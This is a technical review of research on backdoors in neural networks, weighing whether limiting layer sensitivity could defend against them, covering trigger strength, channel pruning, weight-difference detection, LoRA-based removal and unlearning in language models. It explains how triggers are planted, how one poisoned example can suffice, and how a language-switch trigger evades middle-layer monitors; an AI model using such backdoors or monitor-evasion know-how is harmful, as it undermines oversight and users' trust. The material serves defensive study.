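Near-isometry may not even slow feature learning, because it limits how strongly a layer responds but not which directions its units respond to. An orthogonal weight matrix can still rotate during training until one of its units lines up with the trigger.

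Slowing all learning may also suppress useful behaviors more than the triggered one. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested training sets with 1, 5 and 10 percent patched images and found that the loss on those images fell faster when there were more of them. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that the speed also depends on the trigger's size and visibility and on the model's complexity. If a network learns a common, conspicuous trigger early, stopping or slowing training sacrifices useful features that are hard to learn before it affects the trigger.

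*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses this speed as a defense. During training, a side branch learns whatever is easiest to learn, so that the main network doesn't have to. This brought attack success close to zero in most tests, even with half of the images poisoned. With only 1 percent poisoned, this defense, too, had trouble separating simple triggers from easily learned normal features. The branch learned some of those features as well, and the main network lost accuracy.

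### When a stronger trigger backfires

The strength of a trigger can differ between training and use. An attacker can edit training images freely but may be able to put only a small sticker on a real sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied this situation for classifiers with a linear score. For a training trigger of strength α, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction is approximately

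$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

where *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the data and the poison fraction. A very weak trigger teaches the classifier little. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough.

With *A*, *B* and *C* all equal to 1, the weight is 0.4 at a training strength of 0.5, peaks at 0.5 when the strength is 1, and drops to 0.24 at a strength of 4. If the attacker can use only a strength of 0.5 after training, the effect falls from 0.25 for a training strength of 1 to 0.12 for a training strength of 4. Clean accuracy improves at the same time, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit distort the classifier less. Flynn and colleagues saw both patterns in an 18-layer residual network that distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5 percent of the images poisoned.

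But if the attacker can use the same strength after training, the effect is αh(α), which is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.94 for the three strengths. The attack then never backfires, and it needs less slope as the trigger grows. A limit on sensitivity is therefore most promising against attackers who cannot strengthen their trigger when they use it, such as those who depend on a small physical sticker.

The theory also identifies the direction in which normal data vary least as the worst for the defender. Seddik and Seddik's formulas give the same result because they measure a trigger relative to the normal variation in its direction. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a trigger in the second direction needs only a quarter of the strength of one in the first. Their text states the opposite, that triggers need less strength in directions with large variation. The corner of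 a handwritten digit image is nearly always black, which may be why a single bright pixel there works so well as a trigger.

### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) examines when a backdoor is possible. It defines the memorization capacity of a type of classifier as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs it can label arbitrarily while still labeling normal data correctly. A backdoor attack exists if the possible triggered inputs include such a set, and none exists if the capacity is zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) adds that a capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors at once.

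A simple case is a linear classifier whose normal data leave some input directions unused. Changing the weights in an unused direction doesn't affect any normal input, so an attacker can put the trigger there. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the data. The number of poisoned examples required doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so their share can approach zero. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), one example suffices if it is strong enough, and for ReLU networks the strength that suffices depends on the local Lipschitz constant.

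Manoj and Blum also proved a result that favors the defender. Suppose all normal inputs lie at least a distance γ from the boundary of a linear classifier. A weight vector of length 1/γ can then give each input a score of at least 1 in favor of its correct label. A trigger no longer than γ can change that score by at most 1, but switching the input to the planted label requires a change of at least 2. A classifier whose weight vector is no longer than 1/γ therefore cannot fit all the clean and poisoned examples, provided there are enough of both.

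With this theorem, a defender who knows that clean data would fit perfectly can take a persistent training error as a sign of poisoning. The theorem does not identify which examples the classifier will get wrong, so on its own it is not enough to remove the poison.

The limit can also exclude longer triggers if it is the tightest that still allows the model to fit the clean data. Fitting the clean examples then takes the full permitted length of the weight vector, so the vector can have no component in a trigger direction at right angles to it. If the limit is 10 percent looser, the weight in the trigger direction can reach 0.46/γ, by Pythagoras's theorem, and a trigger 4.4 times as long as γ can produce the required change.

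A nonlinear network doesn't have to share its slope this way. It can respond at full strength both to normal differences near the normal images and to the trigger near the triggered images. The ReLU detector, which stays flat until a patch appears, works this way.

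## How trained models detect their triggers

The proposal to limit gain is based on the idea that triggers need amplification that ordinary behavior doesn't. If so, the parts of a backdoored network that respond to the trigger should have unusually high gain, and ordinary behavior should depend little on those parts. Researchers can check this in trained models by examining the weights, or by changing one part and seeing whether the trigger still works. The best evidence for high gain comes from image classifiers. Studies of language models cast doubt on whether triggers use different parts of the network from ordinary behavior.

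### Pruning the most sensitive channels

A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which looks for one pattern at every position in the image. Zheng and colleagues expected a channel that detects a trigger to be abnormally sensitive to the input, and they estimated each channel's sensitivity from the weights alone. The Lipschitz constant of the map from the image to channel *k* of layer *l* obeys

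$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_k^{l})\le\lVert w_k^{l}\rVert\prod_{i<l}\sigma(W^{i})$$

where *w*ₖ holds the channel's own weights and σ(*W*ⁱ) is the spectral norm of an earlier layer. All channels in a layer share the same product, so only their own weights matter when one compares them.

Channel Lipschitz pruning starts by merging each convolution with the normalization that follows it, which in a finished network multiplies each channel by a fixed number. It then arranges each channel's weights as a small matrix, with one row per input channel, and takes the largest singular value as an approximation of the channel's norm. From these values it computes the layer's mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and it sets to zero every channel whose value exceeds

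$$\mu+u\,s$$

The method's only setting is *u*. If a layer's channel norms have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, *u* = 3 puts the threshold at 1.6, and the method deletes a channel with a norm of 2.1.

To test the method's premise, Zheng and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10. They ran the same images through it with and without the patch and recorded how much each channel's output changed on average. This trigger-activated change correlated strongly with the bound. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure this change but can still compute the bound from the weights.

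They then pruned networks with seven different backdoors on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 98.7 to 2.8 percent and clean accuracy from 94.0 to 93.4 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, attack success fell from 97.5 to 1.9 percent and clean accuracy from 63.4 to 62.4 percent. Retraining the CIFAR-10 networks on 500 clean images instead of pruning them left average attack success at 36.1 percent. Pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. It did worst against an attack that generates a different trigger for every image. That attack still succeeded on 9.9 percent of the CIFAR-10 images.

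The rows of the published table comparing poison fractions seem to be in reverse order. The row labeled 1 percent repeats several of the main results, which used 10 percent. Reversing the rows also makes the table match the text, which describes the attack with correct labels as the hardest case. With that correction, this attack's trigger still worked about 10 percent of the time after pruning when 1 percent of the images carried it, compared with 2.8 percent of the time when 10 percent of the images did. For the other attacks, the fraction made little difference.

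These results strongly support premise (a), that triggers need a steeper response than ordinary behavior. In unconstrained networks, the trigger seems to rely on a few high-gain channels that the networks can do without.

But pruning differs from a limit on gain in two ways. Its threshold is relative to the layer, so multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten doesn't change which channels it deletes. It also deletes a suspicious channel completely instead of scaling it down. Reducing the channel in the example from 2.1 to the threshold of 1.6 would leave 76 percent of its signal, which could easily be enough for the trigger to work.

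The result also does not show that a network without outliers would be free of backdoors. In a fully connected layer with an orthogonal weight matrix, every row has length 1, so all channels have the same bound and none stands out for pruning to remove. Such a layer can still contain the trigger detector described earlier. An attacker who anticipates these defenses can design a backdoor whose trigger is not linked to high gain.

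The right threshold also varies. Zheng and colleagues used *u* = 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the best value was about 9, which didn't work for the other architectures, though values between 3 and 4 did reasonably well for all of them. In a layer with *K* channels, no value can lie more than √(*K* − 1) standard deviations above the mean. A threshold of 9 therefore can't remove anything from a layer with 64 channels, where the limit is 7.9. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and so has to choose *u* without that measurement.

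### Gaps between a channel and the network

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticize the method but don't test it. They point out that Zheng and colleagues evaluate each channel by an upper bound and don't thoroughly discuss how a channel's Lipschitz constant relates to the whole network's. The relation can be weak. For example, pruning removes a channel with a norm of 2.1 and keeps one with a norm of 1.0, even if the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 1.5, so that they contribute 0.21 and 1.5.

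The other objection is that estimates of Lipschitz constants from observed data tend to be too high. This applies less directly to channel pruning, which uses no data, although bounds computed from weights are often loose too.

Xu and colleagues' own method tests how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights. It searches for the changes, of up to 30 percent on CIFAR-10, that most increase the loss on clean images. In a backdoored network, these changes push many images toward the attacker's target class, while in a clean network the errors spread over all classes. Combined with a search for suspicious features, the test correctly classified 97.2 percent of the CIFAR-10 networks. Training the backdoored networks to resist such changes reduced average attack success from 99.3 to 2.2 percent and clean accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 percent. Backdoored networks are therefore unusually sensitive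 to some changes in their weights, but this doesn't imply that their output changes sharply with the input.

The same experiments also give evidence about whether triggers use separate features. Xu and colleagues looked for a mask that divides a network's last internal features into two groups, one that classifies clean images correctly and one that doesn't. For three elaborate attacks, the second group did no better than chance on clean images, with losses between 2.25 and 2.80, compared with 2.30 for guessing evenly among ten classes. For the plain patch, the second group's loss was 0.26, so both groups could classify clean images and the mask had failed to isolate the backdoor.

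Group size may partly explain the contrast. The second group contained about 72 percent of the features for the patch but only 4 to 13 percent for the three elaborate attacks. A group with so few features might classify badly even in a clean network.

A trigger's overlap with ordinary features could even help a defender. According to *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), triggers that alter the entire image share so many features with clean images that brief training on clean data suppresses them. Other results on CIFAR-10 support this for a trigger that warps the image but contradict it for one blended into the whole image. Training on clean images reduced the warp trigger's success rate to 9.4 percent in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and 1.1 percent in Xu and colleagues' experiments, while the blended trigger still succeeded 70.3 and 99.99 percent of the time, respectively.

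### From Latin words to French output

For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from the French-English models with the Latin triggers. Lasnier and colleagues identified the important attention heads by activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin phrase with the same number of tokens as the real trigger. They replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. They used the same method to find the heads involved in ordinary language choice, comparing contexts in the target language with contexts in English.

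In the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two top-ten lists share three to six heads. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so the trigger didn't create these heads.

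The most strongly shared head in each model also produced similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity of these outputs (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger is three words, which the model splits into nine tokens. They measured the switch by subtracting the average score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. The median difference was −0.7 without the trigger, 5.5 with it, and −0.5 with the same nine tokens in random order.

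In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the position of the last one. No single head accounted for more than about 3 percent of the trigger's effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. The effect depends heavily on the order of the tokens within each word and much less on the order of the words. Five of the six possible word orders switched the language at least 96 percent of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so 70 percent of the time.

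The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language classifiers don't detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish French from English text. These classifiers recognized ordinary French at every layer but labeled the triggered state as English in most of the middle and later layers. The signal must still have been present, because disrupting the last trigger position at any layer stopped the switch.

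They describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. Their evidence for this is weaker, because their 30 sentence pairs gave no consistent French direction in the layers where the signal was best hidden. The classifiers' failure does show that a monitor that checks the middle layers for French would probably miss this trigger.

In the last layer, the feed-forward block converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens. It accounted for about 62 percent of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributed another 22 percent, but that share varied widely between prompts.

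Both studies found that the model recognizes the trigger early, within the first 7.5 to 25 percent of the layers according to Lasnier and colleagues. They differ more about the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues found some of their strongest heads there, while Kulumba and colleagues found little constructive contribution before the final block. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different replacements for the trigger and different measures of success.

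In the path both studies describe, many heads each contribute a little to the signal at the start, and the signal then passes through more than twenty layers that add little to it. Neither study measured gain, but the signal doesn't appear to start faint and grow from layer to layer, so near-isometric layers would let it through.

### What shared parts mean for removal

Like the shared heads, the final feed-forward block makes the trigger hard to remove selectively, because it also processes the signals of ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the trigger by disrupting one position, but in some cases the model then produced nonsense. They did not measure on a large scale how much the disruption damaged the model's normal French.

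Targeting the early heads that assemble the trigger would be more selective, because they had almost no effect when the nine tokens were in random order. But so many heads share this work that a defender would have to find and change a whole group of them, and a uniform cap can't target them specifically.

The models also don't always need the shared heads. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the heads on both lists, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. For French, switching them off in the two larger models had almost no more effect than switching off random heads. They suspect that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. In that case, removing the shared heads would neither disable the trigger nor do much damage to ordinary French.

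### Reading a trigger from changes in the weights

High gain can be a useful sign of a backdoor even if reducing it wouldn't remove the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers added by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The test models answered questions about capital cities, but after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested.

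The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect model. It then multiplies each vocabulary token's vector at a given layer by this difference and measures the length of the result. This length is the weight change's gain for that token.

On its own the measure is nearly useless. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the training data, and the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own history in a few clean models:

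$$z(k)=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,x(k)\rVert-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here *x*(*k*) is the vector for token *k*, and μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in comparisons between clean models. Suppose an ordinary token scores 5.0, with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is 0.5. If a trigger token scores 1.2, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its *z* is 6, so it is more suspicious than the ordinary token despite its lower score.

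The method takes each token's highest *z* across several early layers and returns one candidate. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, and it named a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models (SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium). It needs a trusted copy of the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions, but it never runs the suspect model.

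These models are small and their task is artificial. An attacker who knows the statistic can also suppress the trace without weakening the backdoor.

In Khilar's most relevant result for the proposal, restoring every weight that the method had examined to its original value left attack success at 97 percent. The conspicuous response to the trigger was therefore a by-product that the backdoor did not depend on. No group of four neighboring layers was necessary for the trigger to work, although the first eight layers together were. A defense that removed only the most sensitive weights would have failed here, unlike in the image classifiers, where deleting the outlying channels was enough.

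### Outweighing the trigger instead of weakening it

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, suppress backdoors by strengthening the clean behavior. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrix *W* and trains only an addition Δ*W*, the product of two thin matrices. The fine-tuned layer uses *W* + *s*Δ*W*, where *s* sets the strength of the addition. Backdoors in *W* often survive LoRA training on clean data. Luong and Chen argue that this is mainly because the addition is too weak and points in the wrong directions, rather than because it has too few independent directions, as is usually assumed.

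Their Proposition 4.2 says how strong the addition has to be in a linear classifier. Let *x*′ be a triggered input of length 1 and let *c* be the vector with 1 for the right label and −1 for the attacker's, so its length is √2. The margin in favor of the right label is

$$M=\langle c,Wx'\rangle+s\,\langle c,\Delta W x'\rangle$$

The spectral norms of *W* and Δ*W* are σ_W and σ_Δ. The addition raises the clean input's margin by at least ρ_cl√2σ_Δ per unit of *s*, and the trigger changes this contribution by at most ρ_tr√2σ_Δ. The second term of the equation is therefore at least *s*(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)√2σ_Δ.

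For the first term, the proposition uses assumption A1, which says that the backdoor works in the original model:

$$\langle c,Wx'\rangle\le-\rho_{bd}\sqrt2\,\sigma_W$$

From this Luong and Chen conclude that the right label wins whenever

$$s>\frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

The conclusion doesn't follow, because A1 sets a minimum on how bad the original margin is, while the proof needs a maximum. With σ_W = 10, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.6, ρ_tr = 0.2 and ρ_bd = 0.3, the formula gives a threshold of 15. But A1 also allows an original margin of −11.3, which is 80 percent of the worst possible value. At *s* = 20, which is above the threshold, the addition may contribute only 5.7, so the margin is still −5.7 and the backdoor still works.

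The repair is simple. An input of length 1 can never produce an original margin below −√2σ_W, so replacing ρ_bd with 1 makes the proposition correct. The threshold in the example rises to 50. (The original formula also holds if ρ_bd stands for the exact strength of the backdoor instead of a minimum.)

The correction affects regularized low-rank adaptation (RoRA), the method that Luong and Chen built on the proposition. After training, RoRA sets *s* to σ_W/σ_Δ, which is 20 in the example. Since ρ_cl − ρ_tr is at most 1, this value cannot exceed the repaired threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that RoRA works, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

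During training, RoRA also randomly switches off part of the original weights, so that the addition has to learn more of the clean task, and penalizes overlap between the addition and the singular directions of *W*. The penalty can single out particular directions only if it leaves some out, because for a square matrix of full rank, a penalty covering all of them just measures the size of the two thin matrices.

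Luong and Chen tested three language models, using either the odd fragment "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive, and in CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The columns for full training, LoRA and RoRA show attack success after training on clean data.

| Model, task and trigger | Full training | LoRA | RoRA | Clean accuracy, LoRA to RoRA |
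|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, fragment | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% | 92.0% to 92.5% |
| LLaMA, SST-2, fragment | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% | 95.9% to 93.7% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% | 95.7% to 95.8% |
| LLaMA, CoLA, fragment | 100% | 100% | 30.2% | 84.9% to 82.3% |
| BERT, CoLA, sentence | 100% | 100% | 60.1% | 80.7% to 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, CoLA, sentence | 98.3% | 99.8% | 74.9% | 82.4% to 79.4% |

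The method worked well on film reviews but much less reliably on grammar, especially with the sentence trigger. For the grammar task, the attacker had planted the backdoor using film reviews, so the clean training data had less in common with the poisoned data.

Strengthening an ordinary LoRA addition also reduced attack success, which stayed near its maximum until *s* was large enough and then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. At *s* = 128, however, clean accuracy fell too. Much of RoRA's effect came from switching off part of the original weights. For RoBERTa with the fragment, this step alone reduced attack success from 99.7 to 10.3 percent. With LLaMA, switching off 5 percent instead of 10 left attack success at 54.1 percent, while switching off 30 percent lowered clean accuracy to 88.6 percent. A defender without the trigger could detect the loss of clean accuracy but not the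 remaining attack success.

None of this requires less amplification. If the addition were orthogonal to the original matrix and had the same spectral norm, the combined layer would have that norm too. If the two overlapped, the norm could as much as double. The label depends on the strength of the clean evidence relative to the trigger, and a uniform reduction in gain would weaken both.

### Removing several triggers by unlearning one

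A defender who knows one trigger can teach the model to ignore it by training it on texts that contain the trigger but continue normally. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) found that this can disable other triggers too. They worked with six language models from three families, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

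Removing one backdoor took 20 training steps, with its trigger in 1 percent of the texts. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German switch or either of the case changes also suppressed the French switch. The same amount of training on texts without triggers had no such effect, so the model wasn't just forgetting. But removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence triggers almost fully effective.

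The result also held for backdoors from different stages of training. In the larger French-English model, removing either of the original language switches removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later.

To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and feed-forward block on texts that contain a given trigger. If removing the French trigger changes three parts by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and another removal changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance between the two removals is the sum of the differences, 0.2. A removal that changes the parts by 0, 0.3 and 0 is at a distance of 0.9. The rank correlation between this distance and the trigger's remaining success was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the French-English models. Success usually stayed high until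 the distance fell below some point, then dropped sharply.

The distance compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals can look alike even if they push the same head in opposite directions. The correlations also pool many steps of each training run, and both quantities tend to fall as a successful run proceeds. The correlations support the idea that related backdoors depend on shared parts, but they don't identify those parts.

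Bouger and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. All the triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger, but removing the emoji trigger weakened the French one. They had not chosen that pair for strong transfer, so this one test is inconclusive.

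The removals barely lowered scores on general tests. The larger French-English model scored 50.0 percent on MMLU, a broad exam in English, with all backdoors in place and 49.9 percent after the removal of the French trigger. Retraining can apparently remove a language switch selectively even when the switch shares heads with ordinary language choice. But the three tests were in English and didn't check whether the model could still write French on request. They also didn't include tasks in which an unfamiliar string of words should change the answer. Responding to such strings is the useful behavior most at risk if the model has learned to ignore them.

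Results from image classifiers are less encouraging. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched backdoored networks for alternative triggers, different patterns that produce the same wrong label, and then trained the networks on images with these patterns and the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers still worked more than 95 percent of the time for three of the four attacks. The paper's explanation is that a backdoor occupies a broad region of the network's internal features, and a single trigger is only one way to reach it.

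## Useful tasks that need sharp responses

In a backdoored model, one small part of the input decides the output. Many useful tasks work the same way. The answer to a question about a long contract may depend on a single clause, and changing one digit changes a sum. Theory and small controlled experiments show which of these tasks a limit on sensitivity would threaten. Almost none of the models in these experiments were trained under such a limit, so the connection to the proposal rests mainly on calculation.

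### Why attention has no overall bound

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow if each token holds a single number. The score between two tokens is then the product of their numbers times a constant *a*, which comes from the query and key weights. A token that holds 0 gives every token the same score, so its output is the plain average of all *N* numbers. If its own number then changes slightly, its output changes at the rate

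$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac1N$$

With *a* = 1 and three tokens that hold 0, *s* and −*s*, the rate is 1 for *s* = 1, about 67 for *s* = 10 and about 6,667 for *s* = 100. The further apart the other tokens are, the more a small change shifts the average toward one of them. The architecture doesn't limit how far apart they can be.

Kim and colleagues proposed a different kind of attention to get a bound without limiting the inputs, in which the score falls with the squared distance between query and key. If queries and keys use the same weight matrix, this attention has a bound that covers all inputs of a given length. But sharing the matrix makes each token's query identical to its own key, so no other token can have a higher score, and a head can never give more than half of its weight to a different token.

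*LipsFormer* (2023) notes that sharing the matrix lowers performance and instead uses the cosine similarity of query and key, which always lies between −1 and 1. Bounded scores make attention easier to control but limit how well it can pick out one token among many.

### The score gap that retrieval needs

Suppose a head has to put 99 percent of its weight on one of *n* tokens, and the other tokens all have the same score. Softmax makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to the score, so the target's score must exceed the others by

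$$g=\ln\big(99\,(n-1)\big)$$

The gap is about 11.5 for 1,000 tokens and 16.1 for 100,000. In both cases, 4.6 of the gap comes from the 99 percent requirement, and the rest is close to the natural logarithm of the number of tokens.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of attention that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its inputs have unit size, meaning that the root mean square (RMS) of each vector's *d* entries is 1. The dot product of a query and a key then lies between −*d* and *d*, and this version divides it by *d*, so two scores can differ by at most 2. A target that scores 2 higher than every other token gets 88 percent of the weight when there are two tokens, 0.7 percent when there are 1,000, and 0.007 percent when there are 100,000.

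These figures assume that all the other keys point directly away from the query. If they are perpendicular to it, the gap is 1 and the target gets 0.27 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens. Standard attention divides by √*d* instead. With 64 entries per vector, the gap can then reach 16, enough to give one token among 1,000 more than 99.9 percent of the weight.

### Sharpness in trained models

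Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) showed in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that even ordinary transformers eventually reach this limit. They call a function sharp if its output depends on only a fixed number of its inputs, however many there are, as the maximum of a list does. If a head's highest and lowest attention scores over *n* tokens differ by at most δ, no token can get more than *e*^δ/*n* of the head's weight. A transformer with a finite vocabulary always has such a δ, so with enough tokens, every head that attends to the whole text can give each token only a small share of its weight.

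A single attention head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights after training, by an amount that depended on how spread out they were, raised accuracy with 16,384 items only to 14.0 percent.

They also proved that the spread of the scores obeys

$$\delta\le2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y\rVert\,\max_i\lVert x_i\rVert$$

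where σ_Q and σ_K are the spectral norms of the query and key matrices, *y* is the vector that produces the query, and the *x*ᵢ are those that produce the keys. A cap on spectral norms therefore limits retrieval directly. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of the language model Gemma 2B had an average spread of 5.7 and a maximum of 14.8. A spread of 5.7 can give one token in 1,000 at most 23 percent of the weight, while 14.8 can give it over 99.9 percent. Scaling both matrices of the sharpest head down by half would reduce its spread to 3.7 and its largest possible weight to under 4 percent. A uniform cap would thus hit the heads best suited to exact retrieval the hardest.

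Scores that are too small can also cause rank collapse, in which all tokens get the same vector. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) analyzes a simplified attention layer that has no residual path and in which all pairs of tokens are equally similar. It multiplies the scores by γ log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens, and finds a threshold for γ. Below the threshold, the tokens collapse, and the mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian approaches 0 as the text gets longer. Above it, each token attends only to itself. For token vectors of length 1 with many dimensions, this mean is close to 1 above the threshold and about a quarter at the threshold. In this model, attention comes close to preserving distances only when it no longer moves information between tokens. Residual connections reduce this conflict in real transformers.

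How fast the scale must grow depends on how the scores behave. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) contrasts two kinds of theory. Theories with fixed scores need a scale of about log *n*, while theories that treat scores as random draws from a bell curve need only about the square root of log *n*. The smaller scale is enough because the highest of many random scores already rises as their number grows.

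### Ways to retrieve under a limit

The simplest fix is to multiply the scores by a larger number. With the 1/*d* version and the most favorable keys, a factor of about 6 is enough for 1,000 tokens and about 8 for 100,000. The part of the layer's Lipschitz bound that comes from the scores grows by the same factor. This increase is moderate in one layer, but if the bounds of twelve such layers are multiplied together, the total would grow by a factor of billions.

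Small changes in the scale of attention scores can greatly affect accuracy. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. At 32,000 tokens, one model with full attention found the right item among similar decoys only 4 percent of the time. Scaling up its queries after training, by up to 14 percent at that length, raised its accuracy to 97 percent. An effect this large is plausible, because increasing a score gap of 10 by 14 percent multiplies the target's advantage by four, which offsets four times as many competitors. At 128,000 tokens, the same method raised accuracy at finding a single planted item from 0 to 98 percent. Accuracy on a harder task, tracing a chain of variable assignments, stayed at about 20 percent or below beyond the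 training length.

Attention can also be too sharp. *SSA* (2025) shows that softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token when its inputs are large, even if that token is irrelevant.

Another option is to replace softmax. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use a family of functions that give exactly zero weight to tokens with low scores. One member of the family subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

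$$p_i=\max(0,\;z_i-\tau)$$

The threshold is set so that the weights add up to 1. A token that outscores every other by 1 gets all the weight, whether there are ten other tokens or 100,000. A model with a learned score scale and weights from this family recalled associated items with 95.3 percent accuracy on sequences of 65,000 tokens, after training on sequences of only 64.

The function is still steep when many tokens are tied, though. If 1,000 tokens have equal scores, raising half of the scores by 0.001 and lowering the other half by 0.001 moves all the weight to the first half. Under softmax, the same change would alter each weight by about 0.1 percent of its value. The function changes gradually when one token clearly leads, but a bound that covers every input has to account for ties.

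Fully hard selection has no finite bound on how sharply its output changes, because the output can jump when two candidates swap places. For each query, Hu and colleagues' best model uses only 32 selected chunks of text and a window of recent tokens. It still found a single item 99 percent of the time at 512,000 tokens. Another model with a fixed selection budget kept its attention about as concentrated but chose the wrong blocks. At 64,000 tokens, it ranked a block with the needed evidence first at most 10 percent of the time in any layer.

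Several layers with limited sharpness can also combine to single out one token. With a gap of 2, the higher-scoring of two tokens gets 88 percent of the weight. Ten rounds of pairwise comparisons, as in a knockout tournament, cover 1,024 tokens and could leave the target with 28 percent of the weight, compared with 0.7 percent in one layer. The 28 percent figure is a best case because it assumes the target achieves the full gap in every round. Without these rounds, a later layer would need a gain of about 136 to restore a signal diluted to 0.7 percent.

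Retrieval doesn't require a Lipschitz constant that grows with the length of the text. Taking the largest value of each feature over all tokens, as many image networks do over positions, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and passes on a single strong signal undiluted. Softmax's averaging causes the conflict, which a designer could avoid. But an attacker's trigger detector could use the same undiluted path.

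### Parity and average sensitivity

Some reasoning tasks depend on every part of the input. The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, compare such tasks by their average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of single-bit changes that would flip the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length.

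Changing any bit flips the parity of a string, so parity on three bits has an average sensitivity of 3. For the majority of three bits, no single change flips the answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three possible changes flip it for each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8, or 1.5. With five bits, the average sensitivity is 5 for parity and 1.875 for majority. In general, parity's average sensitivity equals the length of the string, while majority's grows with the square root of the length. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length.

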